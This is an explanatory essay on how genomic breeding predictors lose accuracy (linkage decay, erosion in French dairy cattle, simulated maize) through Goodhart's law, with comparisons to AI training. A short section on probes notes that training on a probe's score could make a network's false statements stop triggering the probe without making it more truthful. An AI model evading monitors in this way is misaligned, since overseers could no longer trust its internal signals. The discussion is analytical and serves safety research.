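# How proxies fail in genomic selection, and what that shows about training AI on its internal signals

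## How a breeder's genomic predictor works, and four ways a proxy can fail

In genomic selection, animal and plant breeders choose parents by a score computed from DNA. The score is a proxy for an individual's breeding value, which nobody can observe directly. Breeding value is the part of an individual's genetic merit that it passes on to its offspring on average. Commercial breeders have used such scores since the late 2000s, and geneticists have studied in some detail how the scores lose accuracy over generations without fresh data.

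A loss like that resembles the failures described by Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The name now covers most cases in which a measure stops tracking its goal because people optimize for the measure. AI developers have begun to run a similar risk by training models on scores computed from the models' own internal activity. Breeding has the longer record, which may hold lessons for AI but may also mislead. No published work seems to make the comparison in full, so the parallels here between herds and neural networks are inferences, except where they are attributed to a named work.

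### From trait records to a score

The breeder starts with a reference population, a group of individuals for which they have both records of the trait, such as milk yield, and DNA readings at many thousands of markers. Markers are positions in the DNA where individuals differ, usually by a single letter, and where a laboratory can read the difference cheaply. Most markers have no effect of their own on the trait.

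From these data the breeder estimates an effect for every marker at once. In the simplest model, the trait record of individual i is

y_i = μ + Σ_j x_ij β_j + e_i

where μ is the average, x_ij is the number of copies of a given variant that individual i carries at marker j, β_j is the effect of that marker, and e_i is everything else, mostly environment. The breeder then turns to young candidates that have DNA readings but no trait records. Multiplying each candidate's marker readings by the estimated effects and adding up the products gives its genomic prediction. The top-ranking candidates become parents. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From linear models to deep learning*, describe the cycle, the selected animals later acquire trait records of their own, and these go back into the reference population to update the model for the next generation.

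Estimating the marker effects is the hard part, because there are often far more markers than animals with records. Meuwissen, Hayes and Goddard (2001), in *Prediction of total genetic value using genome-wide dense marker maps*, showed in a simulation that the problem was manageable. They tried to estimate about 50,000 effects (for short combinations of neighboring markers) from a limited number of trait records, and measured accuracy as breeders do, by the correlation between predicted and true breeding value. Ordinary least squares could not fit all the effects together. Keeping only the largest ones led to overestimates, and accuracy in the next generation was 0.32. A method that assumed equal variance for every chromosome segment, and so pulled all the estimates toward zero, reached 0.73. Bayesian methods that let the variance differ between segments reached 0.85, even when their starting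 assumptions were wrong.

The United States dairy evaluation adopted genomic selection in 2007 (Johnsson, 2023, *Genomics in animal breeding from the perspectives of matrices and molecules*). The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding (CDCB), which runs the evaluation, had DNA readings from 13 million animals by June 2026 (CDCB, *National Cooperator Database*). The calculation used 69,200 markers as of April 2024, and newly tested animals get their scores weekly (CDCB, *Genomic Evaluations*).

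Genomic prediction mainly saves cattle breeders time. A bull gives no milk, so breeders used to wait for his daughters' milk records before they could judge him confidently. A genomic prediction is available while he is still a calf. Johnsson reports that in pigs, genomics raised the accuracy of selection by 50% for several traits.

Trait records take longer to collect than DNA readings, and Jannink (2010), in *Dynamics of long-term genomic selection*, expected breeders to update their models less often than they selected. The drawback of selecting this quickly is that some rounds rely on marker effects estimated in an earlier generation, so it matters how long those estimates stay accurate.

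### Why a marker with no effect can predict

Suppose a mutation that raises milk yield arose long ago in one cow, on a chromosome that happened to carry the letter T at a nearby marker. Descendants that inherited the mutation usually inherited the T with it. Many generations later, cattle with T still carry the mutation more often than cattle without T. A regression of milk yield on the marker will find a positive effect for T, even though T itself does not affect milk yield.

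Geneticists call the position of such a mutation a causal locus, and they call the statistical association between variants at two positions linkage disequilibrium. Zhang and colleagues note that past bottlenecks and selection left livestock with long stretches of associated DNA, so a marker can be associated with a causal locus some distance away. The breeder doesn't need to find the causal locus. Johnsson calls this the statistical perspective on the genome, in which markers are signs of ancestry and breeders stay agnostic about what the markers do. Johnsson credits the success of genomic selection to this agnosticism.

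The association does not last forever, because chromosomes exchange segments when an animal makes eggs or sperm. Call the marker variant A and the causal variant B. Let p_A and p_B be their frequencies, and p_AB the share of chromosomes that carry both. The usual measure of the association is

D = p_AB − p_A p_B

which is zero when the two variants occur independently. Let c be the recombination rate, the chance that an exchange separates the two positions in one generation. A fraction 1 − c of chromosomes passes on the pair intact, and a share p_AB of those carry both variants. The remaining fraction c draws its two positions from different parental chromosomes, which under random mating are independent, so a share p_A p_B of those carry both. The new p_AB is (1 − c)p_AB + c p_A p_B. Subtracting p_A p_B leaves (1 − c)D, and repeating this for t generations gives

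D_t = D_0(1 − c)^t

The association weakens over generations, which is called linkage decay. At c = 0.01, about 90% of the association survives ten generations, and half survives 69. At c = 0.5, the value for positions on different chromosomes, it halves every generation, so less than a thousandth remains after ten.

So linkage between close neighbors decays too slowly to explain a sharp loss of accuracy within two or three generations. But according to *Linkage disequilibrium measures for fine-scale mapping of disease loci are revisited*, the rule holds only assuming a deterministic population model, a constant recombination rate, and variant frequencies that do not change over time. Selection violates the last condition because its purpose is to change variant frequencies. Jannink points out that after the first cycles, recombination and shifting frequencies both affect the markers' predictive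 ability, and that their joint effect is hard to work out analytically.

Genomic predictions also draw on information other than linkage disequilibrium. Markers show which family an animal belongs to and, within that family, which pieces of a parent's chromosomes it inherited. In *Predicting the accuracy of genomic predictions*, Dekkers, Su and Cheng (2021) treat family information separately, citing earlier work that found each source of accuracy builds up and erodes at its own rate. The accuracy from family information erodes quickly because the candidates become more distantly related to the recorded animals with each generation.

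*Persistence of accuracy of genomic estimated breeding values over generations* (2011) shows this pattern in real layer chickens. The researchers trained predictors on early data only and tracked their accuracy across later generations for 16 traits. Predictions from family trees alone became practically useless for some traits once more than three generations separated the training birds from the test birds. Marker-based predictions kept substantial accuracy even after five generations. Their accuracy fell most in the first generation, which the researchers attributed to the loss of family information.

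*Incorporating information of causal variants in genomic prediction* simulated a livestock population, trained models on five generations and tested them on the next five, with some causal loci included among the markers. When those loci accounted for 5% of the genetic variance, every method lost accuracy at about the same rate. When they accounted for 80%, a model that handled them separately from the ordinary markers lost less accuracy than the standard one. This would be expected if weakening linkage between markers and causal loci causes part of the decline, because a model that uses a causal locus directly doesn't need a linked marker to track it.

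### Four types of Goodhart effect

None of this yet amounts to Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. An association that recombination would have worn away even without selection therefore does not qualify.

Their formal model has a set of possible states, a true goal G that assigns each state a value, and a proxy M that the optimizer, which they call the regulator, can actually see. The regulator keeps the states whose M lies above a cut-off and discards the others. This describes one round of genomic selection if the states are candidate animals, G is breeding value and M is the genomic prediction. A footnote extends the model to evolutionary selection, where the states selected in one generation determine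 which states are likely in the next.

**Regressional Goodhart.** Here the proxy is the goal plus noise:

M = G + noise

Choosing the highest M selects for lucky noise as well as high G, so the winners' G tends to fall short of their M. If goal and noise are independent and normal with mean zero and equal variance, a candidate with M = 2 has an expected G of only 1. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most basic type of proxy failure and call it unavoidable for any inexact measure. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) add in *Embedded Agency* that a Bayesian estimate, which pulls noisy values toward typical ones, removes the predictable overestimate, provided its assumptions fit the world. It does not necessarily lead to better choices, because it contains no more information than the noisy measure.

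Breeders have long done something similar. When Meuwissen and colleagues kept only the largest estimated effects, they overestimated them, which is a small example of regressional failure. Their better methods shrink the estimates, which is a Bayesian remedy. If genomic predictions are still too high after shrinkage, as they have been for some French dairy cattle, noise alone doesn't explain the error, and some assumption in the model may be wrong.

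**Extremal Goodhart.** Selection can also move the population into a region where the learned relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two versions of this. In one, the model was a simplification that worked well enough on the original data, like a straight line fitted to a short piece of a curve, and selection pushes into the part where the neglected curvature matters. In the other, the relationship itself changes at some boundary a:

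G = M + x where M ≤ a, and G = M + y where M > a

Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low beyond its design limit, so the relationship between readings and damage changes there. In breeding, the likely cause of a similar failure is interaction between genes. A marker model estimates substitution effects, the average change in breeding value from swapping one variant for the other in a given population. If an effect depends on how common other variants are, it changes as selection alters their frequencies.

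**Causal Goodhart** requires an intervention that changes the system and breaks the link between proxy and goal, whereas regressional and extremal effects need only selection among existing states. Manheim and Garrabrant list three places where a regulator might intervene: a shared cause of the proxy and the goal, a step in the causal chain from goal to proxy, or the proxy itself. A teacher who alters grades intervenes on the proxy itself, so the grades rise although the students have learned nothing more.

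*Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant's earlier post, defines causal failure more loosely. It includes any case where raising the proxy fails to raise the goal because the correlation between them was not causal in the right way. The post's example is someone who notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball to grow taller. Garrabrant notes that a causal failure disappears when one samples cases that already have a high proxy value instead of raising the value, which gives a way to check for one. The later paper is stricter, and counts the failure as regressional or extremal if a regulator misreads the causal structure but only selects.

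On the stricter definition, the failures that come from selecting on a marker are not "causal", because choosing a bull changes neither his DNA nor his breeding value. The earlier post could be read as classifying any failure of a marker as causal, since the marker and the trait are associated through shared ancestry and neither affects the other. An intervention in the strict sense would be editing a marker that has no effect on milk yield. The calf's score would rise, but its daughters would give no more milk.

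**Adversarial Goodhart**, the last type, needs another agent with different goals. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the regulator's proxy is M_R = G_R + X, where G_R is the regulator's goal and X is an error. The agent sees this choice and then selects on M_A = G_A · X, where G_A is the agent's own goal. If X is centered on zero, M_A has no correlation with G_A across all states. But the regulator's selection creates one, because it keeps states with high M_R, where X tends to be large and positive, and among those states a high M_A goes with a high G_A. Manheim and Garrabrant treat incentives separately as the cobra effect, named after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

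Demski and Garrabrant argue that a search through a rich enough space is bound to include some elements that implement adversarial strategies, so an optimizer can produce its own adversary. This is a reason for caution about ruling out adversarial failure in a herd, even though cows don't plan to exploit the breeder's index. Demski and Garrabrant also suggest that the four types tend to appear in order as optimization power rises: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. If so, a method that has held up under weak selection has not been tested against the types that appear under stronger selection.

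### Probes, and training on what they read

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps, and its activations are the numbers it computes along the way. A large language model produces thousands of them at each of its many layers for every word or fragment of a word. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from these numbers. To build one for truthfulness, a researcher runs the model on statements already labeled true or false, records the activations, and fits a weight to each number so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. The procedure resembles a breeder's, with activations in place of marker readings and labels in place of trait records. The researcher doesn't need to know what any one activation does, just as the breeder doesn't need to know what a marker does. The resulting score relies on an association that held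 in the labeled examples but may not hold elsewhere.

Developers can use a probe only to monitor a model. Training on internal signals makes the probe's score part of the reward or loss, the quantity that training raises or lowers by adjusting the network's weights. A bull's marker readings stay fixed whatever the breeder does with his score, but a network's weights produce its activations, so training can change the activations it produces for the same statement. The network's truthfulness score might improve because its answers became more truthful, or because its false statements no longer produce the pattern the probe detects. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, training on internal signals looks closer to intervention than to selection, and researchers dispute how dangerous it is.

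### A test for sorting the cases

Whether a fall in a predictor's accuracy is a Goodhart effect depends on its cause, which the accuracy figure alone does not show. Comparing breeding schemes can help identify the cause. The following test is inferred from Manheim and Garrabrant's definition and does not appear in their paper or in the breeding literature. It starts with one population and one predictor, fitted once. The population is bred forward in three separate runs, with parents chosen at random in one, by true breeding value in another, and by the predictor in the third. Comparing the runs then shows where the failure appears.

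If a predictor's accuracy falls as much when breeders choose parents at random as when they select on its predictions, the predictor has gone out of date because linkage has decayed or because the current animals are more distantly related to the recorded ones. Optimization did not cause the fall, so it is not a Goodhart effect.

If accuracy instead holds up when breeders choose parents at random but falls when they select on true breeding value, selection has caused the drop by moving the population away from the one used to estimate the marker effects. The predictor's errors can't be responsible, because nobody selected on the predictor. Of the four types, extremal Goodhart fits this case best.

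A failure that appears only under selection on the predictor, or is clearly worse there, involves the score itself. It may be regressional, or it may be adaptation against the predictor, meaning any process that favors variants because they score well while lacking what the score is supposed to indicate. The test cannot distinguish the two, so someone has to examine the mechanism.

The run with selection on true breeding value also matters because accuracy can fall even when the predictor gets no worse. Accuracy is a correlation, so it shrinks when breeding value varies less. If prediction errors are independent of breeding value and both have a variance of 1, accuracy is about 0.71. If the variance in breeding value then halves and the errors stay the same, accuracy falls to about 0.58. Strong selection of any kind tends to use up genetic variance. In a barley simulation by Jannink, gains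 from genomic selection flattened out after about 12 cycles, and the most immediate cause was lost variance. An analyst who compared only random mating with selection on the predictor could easily blame the predictor for a drop in accuracy caused by lost variance.

Jannink cites that two-way comparison from earlier work by the geneticist William Muir, in which accuracy fell much faster when breeders selected on the predictions than when mating was random. The result shows that selection speeds up the loss of accuracy, but not whether selection on true merit would have done the same.

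For a neural network, the matching runs would be further training without the probe's score, training on the true labels, and training on the probe's score. Researchers can do all three wherever they have reliable labels. Livestock geneticists can make the equivalent comparison only in simulation, because no breeder ever sees a true breeding value. In a working herd the evidence is less direct, and much of it comes from checking predictions for young bulls against their daughters' later milk yields.

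## French dairy cattle whose genomic predictions run too high

The checks on young bulls look for a mistake that can arise with even a single milk record. Suppose a cow gives 1,000 kg more milk in a year than her contemporaries, the cows of about the same age in the same herd. Part of that surplus comes from her genes and part from luck, such as a year without illness. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from variation in breeding value. If it is 0.3, her expected breeding value is only 300 kg above that of her contemporaries. With y for her record and g for her breeding value, both measured from the contemporaries' average, and h² for heritability,

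E(g | y) = h² y

A breeder who expected the full 1,000 kg would be disappointed. This is regressional Goodhart at its simplest, with luck as the noise.

### What shrinkage cures and what it leaves

The remedy is to shrink the record before relying on it, from 1,000 kg to 300 kg in this case. Best linear unbiased prediction (BLUP), which the geneticist Charles Henderson developed, does this for a whole population at once. It combines each animal's records with those of its relatives, and shrinks more where there is less information. The version that breeders routinely use with markers shrinks the marker effects:

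ŝ = (M′M + λI)⁻¹ M′y

Here M is the table of marker readings, y is now the whole list of trait records, ŝ is the list of estimated marker effects, and I is the identity matrix. The number λ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the marker effects, so noisier records pull every estimate closer to zero.

Shrinkage corrects the forecast but does not improve the choice of animals. Suppose milk records have a standard deviation of 1,000 kg and a breeder keeps the top 5% of cows. Their records will average about 2,060 kg above the herd average, and their breeding values about 620 kg above it. Multiplying every record by 0.3 gives the correct forecast of 620 kg, but it leaves the cows in the same order, so the breeder keeps the same ones. A breeder who could see true breeding values would pick different cows and gain about 1,130 kg. Only better information, such as more records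 per cow or data from more relatives, can recover any of the 510 kg difference.

If the shrinkage is right, predictions should pass a simple test. Legarra and Reverter (2018), in *Semi-parametric estimates of population accuracy and bias of predictions of breeding values*, describe a version in which the breeder predicts breeding values for a group of animals from old data, waits for new records, and predicts them again. The slope of the later predictions on the earlier ones is

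b = cov(û_later, û_early) / var(û_early)

and its expected value is 1. Interbull, the organization that coordinates dairy bull evaluations between countries, instead compares a young bull's prediction with twice his daughters' later deviation in yield, because daughters inherit only half of his breeding value on average. The expected slope is again 1. An early prediction that made proper use of its data has errors unrelated to its own size, so a bull predicted to be 400 kg better than another should turn out 400 kg better on average. Henderson proved that the underlying equality holds even in a population under selection, provided the model accounts for the selection correctly.

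With a slope below 1, the predictions are too spread out. *Use of the linear regression method to evaluate population accuracy of predictions* states that the animals selected will have lower breeding values than predicted. The worst candidates exceed their predictions, but breeders rarely see this because they don't breed from them.

### Slopes of 0.8 to 0.9

According to Legarra and Reverter, when dairy breeders first used genomic predictions, young bulls with high predictions turned out worse than predicted once their daughters had milk records. Boichard, Fritz and colleagues (2022), in *Long-distance associations generate erosion of genomic breeding values of candidates for selection*, report that validation studies still commonly find slopes between 0.8 and 0.9. At a slope of 0.85, a bull predicted to be 400 kg above the other candidates is on average 340 kg above them.

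Noise in the records should not make the predictions run too high, because BLUP already allows for it. Linkage between neighboring positions decays too slowly to be the cause. When Dekkers and colleagues considered recombination along the chromosome, the share of a prediction that survived each generation was typically above 97%.

Boichard's group, mostly at INRAE, the French agricultural research institute, proposed that markers also absorb the effects of distant causal loci, even on other chromosomes. Suppose a popular bull carried a variant on chromosome 1 that raises milk yield and, by coincidence, an uncommon marker variant on chromosome 5. Cows with more of his ancestry are more likely to carry both. In a reference population full of his descendants, the chromosome 5 marker therefore predicts milk yield, and the regression assigns it part of the chromosome 1 variant's effect. But the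 two chromosomes are inherited independently, so the association halves with each generation, and that part of the marker's estimated effect fades with it. Boichard and colleagues call this loss "erosion".

New associations replace the old ones. Each generation comes from a limited number of parents, so chance creates associations between other pairs of positions, and the average level of association across the genome stays about the same. A breeder who re-estimates marker effects in a newer reference population will therefore pick up new long-distance associations, which will also fade.

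BLUP doesn't allow for this. It shrinks the marker effects because the data are noisy, but then applies them to the calves as if a marker's effect were the same in every generation. That assumption is wrong, and Bayesian shrinkage removes the predictable overestimate described in the previous section only if its assumptions are correct.

### Evidence from six breeds and a simulation

Boichard and colleagues first checked whether such associations exist. In each of six French dairy breeds, they took every twentieth marker and computed about three million correlations between markers on different chromosomes. Most were tiny, but in the Vosgienne, a mountain breed with 2,617 cows in its reference population, 33% of pairs had a correlation stronger than 0.05 in either direction. In the Holstein, with 362,363 cows, 1.5% did. The full journal version, *Erosion of estimated genomic breeding values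 with generations is due to long distance associations* (Boichard, Fritz and colleagues, 2025), revised these shares to 34% in the Vosgienne and 2% to 3% in the three largest breeds. Even a few percent matters, because each causal locus then has some correlation with hundreds or thousands of distant markers.

To find out how much of a prediction comes from distant loci, the researchers needed to know where the causal loci were, so they simulated them. They took the real DNA readings of 69,220 Normande cows on the first five chromosomes, which carried 13,608 markers. They then chose 200 of these positions at random on the first four chromosomes, gave each an effect on an invented trait with a heritability of 0.3, and left the fifth chromosome without any causal loci. If P is the table of readings at the causal loci and q the list of their true effects, the trait records are y = Pq + e. Putting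 this into the BLUP formula splits each estimated marker effect into parts, one for each causal locus. The part of marker i's effect that comes from causal locus j is

f_ij = c_i M′ p_j q_j

where c_i is row i of the matrix (M′M + λI)⁻¹ and p_j is the column of P for locus j. The product M′p_j measures how closely each marker is associated with that locus. A marker can therefore acquire an effect from any locus it is associated with, wherever that locus is.

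The table gives each class's share of the sum of squared contributions, averaged over 30 repetitions. Distances are in millions of DNA letters.

| Where the marker is | Causal loci included among the markers | Causal loci left out |
|---|---|---|
| At the causal locus itself | 95.2% | 0% |
| Less than 5 million letters away | 4.6% | 73.8% |
| 5 to 20 million letters away | 0.1% | 19.6% |
| Over 20 million letters away, same chromosome | 0.02% | 0.6% |
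| On a different chromosome, among the first four | 0.02% | 2.4% |
| On chromosome 5, which has no causal loci | 0.02% | 3.5% |

The right-hand column is closer to a real evaluation, because marker panels miss most causal loci. In that column, about 6% of the total came from loci on other chromosomes. Markers on chromosome 5 acquired effects although nothing on that chromosome influenced the trait. When the panel included the causal loci, the contributions from other chromosomes almost disappeared.

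Adding up squared effects understates the problem because it ignores how small effects combine. A thousand markers with tiny effects can shift a prediction substantially if cows tend to carry the favorable variants together. In 2025, Boichard and colleagues computed a separate partial prediction for each class of distance and compared how much these varied between cows. This time they spread the causal loci over all five chromosomes. Distant loci accounted for about 7% of the variance with 100 causal loci and about 25% with 500. The increase matters for a trait like milk yield, which depends on a great many loci.

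The researchers also used a real evaluation, the genomic predictions for resistance to paratuberculosis, an intestinal disease, in French Holsteins. They computed how much of the variance in these predictions remained if they treated parts of the genome as independent. Treating each marker as independent left only 1% of the variance. Treating blocks of 500 markers as independent left 47%, and treating whole chromosomes as independent left 58%. The remaining 42% came from covariances between chromosomes, meaning that cows that scored well on one chromosome tended to score well on others.

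In 2025 the researchers called this case "quite extreme". The trait has a heritability of only 0.15, and the evaluation relied on 12,431 animals with DNA readings from a single region. The prediction may also erode by less than 42%, because cows from a good family may really carry favorable variants on many chromosomes. Their scores would then covary between chromosomes even if every marker effect were correct. The simulation is better evidence that markers absorb effects from elsewhere in the genome, because the researchers knew where every simulated causal locus was.

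The reason markers absorb so much is less certain. In the 2023 conference paper *Methods to Estimate Erosion Factors of Genomic Breeding Values of Candidates*, Boichard, Fritz and colleagues wrote that shrinkage was probably responsible. BLUP shrinks the estimated effects of markers next to a causal locus, so distant markers can absorb the part of the locus's effect left unexplained. If so, shrinkage, which is used to correct regressional failure, would have caused some of the erosion. But on this account distant loci should matter most when there are few of them and their effects are large. The 2025 simulations showed the opposite, and the group wrote that it could not confirm the idea.

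### Correcting a calf's prediction

A calf's genomic prediction has two parts. One is the average of its parents' breeding values. The other is the calf's predicted deviation from that average, which depends on which half of each parent's DNA it happened to inherit. If the parents are in the reference population, their values rest partly on actual records, and Boichard and colleagues leave them alone. They shrink only the deviation:

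corrected prediction = PA + (1 − ρ)^k (raw prediction − PA)

PA is the parent average, ρ is the share of the deviation lost per generation, and k is the number of generations between the calf and the reference population.

Suppose a calf's parents average +600 kg, its raw prediction is +1,000 kg, and erosion is 0.15. After one generation the corrected value is 600 + 0.85 × 400 = 940 kg. The raw prediction was 60 kg too high, which is 15% of the 400 kg deviation from the parents' average and 6% of the raw prediction itself.

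The gap widens if breeders use parents so young that they have no records either, because the formula must then correct the parents first. Suppose the grandparents, who do have records, average +400 kg, and both parents have raw predictions of +600 kg. The parents' corrected value is 400 + 0.85 × 200 = 570 kg. The calf's own deviation of 400 kg is multiplied by 0.85 twice, once for each generation, which reduces it to 289 kg. The calf's corrected value is therefore 570 + 289 = 859 kg, and the overshoot grows from 60 kg to 141 kg. For this reason, Boichard and colleagues warn that schemes which speed up the generations without adding new records may be less attractive than they look.

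An overshoot need not lead to worse choices. If every candidate's prediction is too spread out by the same proportion, the order of the candidates doesn't change. *Level-biases in estimated breeding values due to the use of different SNP panels over time in ssGBLUP* makes the related point that inflation matters less for genetic progress when a breeding organization uses only young bulls. Erosion is more harmful because it affects only a calf's deviation from its parents' average, so raw predictions favor calves that appear to be far better than their parents. Suppose a second calf has a raw prediction of +980 kg and parents that average +900 kg. It ranks below the first calf on raw predictions, but should rank above it because its corrected value is 968 kg and the first calf's is 940 kg.

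Boichard and colleagues report that the French national cattle evaluation has corrected for erosion since March 2022.

### Measuring the erosion

The value 0.15 in the example is close to later estimates. The 2023 and 2025 papers describe two methods, both of which use real DNA readings and simulated causal loci. The first method simulates a new generation. For the Normande, the researchers drew 1,000 sires and 50,000 dams at random from the reference population and simulated 50,000 calves. They predicted the calves' breeding values once with marker effects from the reference population and once with effects re-estimated among the calves, then regressed the second set on the first. The slope is the share of the original prediction that still holds among the calves. The second method keeps the original cows but reduces each contribution f_ij according to the recombination rate between marker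 and locus, down to half its value when the two are on different chromosomes. It then doubles the resulting loss, because a calf inherits DNA from two parents.

In the 2025 paper, the surviving share was 0.84 based on the simulated generation and 0.87 based on the recombination rates. Both fall within the range of slopes that breeders observe. The agreement is encouraging but should not carry too much weight, because the simulations put 200 causal loci on five chromosomes. Boichard and colleagues call this choice "quite arbitrary" and expect stronger erosion across all 29 chromosomes.

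Erosion also makes predictions less reliable than breeders assume, where reliability is the square of accuracy. In an example from the 2025 paper, 90% of the prediction persists each generation and the reliability of the genomic information is 0.6 in the reference population. For a calf whose parents both have DNA readings and trait records, total reliability drops from 0.67 to 0.60 once erosion is included. If neither parent has trait records, it drops from 0.63 to 0.45.

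A related method estimates the loss of accuracy directly. Cuyabano, Boichard and Gondro (2024), in *Expected values for the accuracy of predicted breeding values*, summarize the genetic similarity between the reference population and the candidates in a single index r, which runs from 0 to 1. If a is the correlation between estimated breeding values and trait records in the reference population, the expected correlation among the candidates is

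R = [(1 + a)^r − (1 − a)^r] / [(1 + a)^r + (1 − a)^r]

Even a perfect prediction correlates imperfectly with a noisy record, so a can be no higher than the square root of heritability. *Measures to quantify the accuracy and the erosion of genomic predicted breeding values* (Cuyabano, Boichard and Gondro, 2022) reports an earlier simulation in which r was 0.49 after one generation, 0.42 after five and 0.33 after ten. With a heritability of 0.3, a is at most 0.55, and the formula reduces that maximum to 0.29, 0.25 and 0.20. Much of the drop from 0.55 to 0.29 may have little to do with erosion, since a describes animals whose own records helped to fit the model and R describes animals with no records of their own. The method performed fairly well on 2,130 real dairy cows, with accuracy significantly above the expected value for only one of four traits.

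Breeders can reduce erosion as well as correct for it. Boichard and colleagues recommend reading the DNA of both parents and keeping the reference population close to the candidates, possibly by dropping the oldest generations. Panels that include causal loci, or markers very near them, should also help, as the left-hand column of the table suggests. Many evaluations also include a separate term for family relationships that the markers miss. In the simulations, this term left the share of distant loci about the same, although one might expect it to absorb the long-distance associations.

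### Other reasons for a low slope

A slope below 1 can have causes other than erosion. Legarra and Reverter show that even with a perfect model, the expected slope is below 1 if the test group is small or consists of a few large families. They also show how much slopes vary by chance. They took 2,111 Brahman beef cattle and hid a random half of the records, repeating this 1,000 times. The animals were contemporaries, so the halves did not differ by generation or selection. Marker-based predictions for the animals with hidden records had an average slope of 0.975, but slopes from single splits ranged from 0.69 to 1.37. A low slope from one modest test is therefore weak evidence of erosion or any other systematic cause. But chance would produce slopes on both sides of 1, so it can't explain why so many dairy studies find slopes below 1.

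A wrong heritability has a more systematic effect. If the model's figure is too high, BLUP gives the records too much weight and shrinks the predictions too little. In the Brahman data, splits that produced a higher heritability estimate had lower slopes, with a correlation stronger than −0.9. Selection can cause this error because choosing similar parents reduces genetic variance. In a dairy example that Legarra and Reverter cite, heritability falls from 0.30 to 0.20. A model that applied the old figure to a selected herd, without information about how breeders had chosen the parents, would overstate the differences between candidates. A slope below 1 can also result from a fault in the later evaluation, if its values are too compressed.

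Low slopes are not universal either. *Genomic evaluation of carcass traits of Korean beef cattle Hanwoo using a single-step marker effect model* reports slopes between 0.97 and 1.06 for genomic predictions of four carcass traits. This is compatible with erosion, which should vary with the population, the trait and the distance to the reference population, but it means a breeder can't apply the Normande's 0.85 elsewhere.

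### Whether the overshoot is a Goodhart effect

The simulated Normande generation is similar to the run in the sorting test where parents were chosen at random. The predictions lost about 16% of their value in that run. Ordinary reproduction is enough to cause this loss without any selection, so the loss is not a Goodhart effect.

The breeder's disappointment depends on selection. If breeders picked calves at random, predictions that were too high would balance those that were too low, and the group would perform as forecast. Breeders who keep only the calves with the highest raw predictions end up with more overestimates than underestimates. This resembles regressional Goodhart, but only partly, because the error comes from associations that fade between generations as well as from noise in the records. BLUP's shrinkage removes the noise component on average, and the French correction adds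 more shrinkage to account for the fading associations.

Selection on these predictions would also favor some variants that do nothing for the trait. In the 2022 simulation, a breeder who followed the raw predictions would have made high-scoring variants on chromosome 5 more common, even though they had no effect on the trait. In a small way, this fits the definition of adaptation against the predictor, although no animal gains anything by deceiving the breeder.

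Boichard and colleagues leave open how much selection adds to erosion. They mention that selection may help create new long-distance associations, but their estimate comes from random parents and covers a single generation. They did not run the other two arms of the sorting test, in which parents are chosen on the predictions or on true breeding values.

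## Simulated populations bred on predicted values, on true values or at random

Müller, Schopp and Melchinger (2017), in *Persistency of Prediction Accuracy and Genetic Gain in Synthetic Populations*, ran all three arms of the sorting test in simulated maize, breeding populations on predicted values, on true values or at random. Plant breeders create a synthetic population by crossing a limited number of parent lines and letting the offspring interbreed. Breeders made the Iowa Stiff Stalk Synthetic from 16 inbred lines in the 1930s, and it has contributed a large share of the genes in today's commercial maize.

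### Thirty cycles without new records

The researchers first simulated an ancestral population whose history had left associations between both distant and neighboring positions in the genome. They drew between 2 and 32 parent lines from it, crossed these in every combination and let the offspring interbreed. In the standard setting, 250 of the descendants served as the reference population, with trait records and DNA readings at about 5,000 markers. The trait depended on 1,000 causal loci, none of them among the markers. The effects of these loci added up and never changed, which ruled out changing gene effects as a reason for a predictor to become less accurate.

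Müller and colleagues fitted the predictor once and never updated it. In each cycle, 10 of 100 candidates became the parents of the next 100. In one set of runs, the parents were the ten with the highest predictions. In another, they were the ten with the highest true breeding values, which are known in a simulation. In the third, they were ten picked at random, which the paper calls "random breeding values" (RBV). The researchers measured the original predictor's accuracy in all three sets, including the two where it didn't influence the choice of parents, and repeated each setting 500 times.

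When Müller and colleagues selected on the predictions, accuracy started between 0.7 and 0.8, dropped substantially after the first cycle and was down to about 0.1 by cycle 30. By then the trait had almost stopped improving. Over the first ten cycles, accuracy fell about as fast with selection on true breeding values as with selection on predictions. It fell much more slowly with random parents. They plot these curves but don't quantify the gap.

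The loss was no smaller when the breeder selected on true values instead of predictions, so most of it seems to come from selection itself rather than from favoring the predictor's errors. But selection on true values was stronger, because its accuracy is 1, and that population changed faster at the causal loci. Selection on predictions was less effective yet did about as much damage, so it may cause some harm that selection on true values does not.

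### Why selecting on the goal wears out the predictor

A small invented example shows how choosing the truly best plants can spoil a predictor of which plants are best. Suppose that half the chromosomes in a herd carry the letter T at some marker and half carry C. A favorable variant at a nearby causal locus adds 100 kg of milk. It is present on 80% of the T chromosomes and 20% of the C chromosomes, so a regression gives T an effect of 60 kg.

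A breeder who keeps only T chromosomes raises the share with the favorable variant from 50% to 80%, a gain of 30 kg per chromosome. The average prediction also rises by 30 kg, because T chromosomes have replaced the half that carried C. But every chromosome now carries T, so the marker no longer helps the breeder find the 20% that lack the favorable variant.

Another breeder, who can see the causal locus, keeps only chromosomes with the favorable variant. Of these, 80% carry T at the marker and 20% carry C, but all are equally good at the causal locus, so the marker has no difference left to predict. The marker is now useless to both breeders. Choosing chromosomes at random would have left the frequencies, and the marker's usefulness, roughly as they were.

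Standard selection theory gives a similar result for a whole genome, although Müller and colleagues do not make this argument. Suppose that predicted and true breeding values are jointly normal with a correlation of r. If a breeder keeps the top fraction of candidates, ranked on either of the two, the correlation among the chosen parents becomes

r′ = r √[(1 − k) / (1 − k r²)]

where k is the share of variance that selection removes from the quantity used for ranking. The formula is the same whichever quantity that is. For the top 10%, k is about 0.83, so an accuracy of 0.75 among the candidates becomes 0.42 among the parents.

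The offspring recover much of the lost variance because each inherits a random half of each parent's DNA. If the predictor works as well on the reshuffled DNA as it did before, accuracy among the offspring is about 0.66. Another round lowers it to 0.64, where it stays.

Geneticists call this loss of variance the Bulmer effect. Selected parents resemble each other in merit, so their families differ less than families of random parents. On these figures, the Bulmer effect could explain an early drop of about 0.1 in accuracy, and it would affect selection on predictions and selection on true values equally. It can't explain the later decline toward 0.1, which requires variants to disappear from the population so that reshuffling can't bring the variance back. In the maize runs, genetic variance fell most after the first cycle and kept falling.

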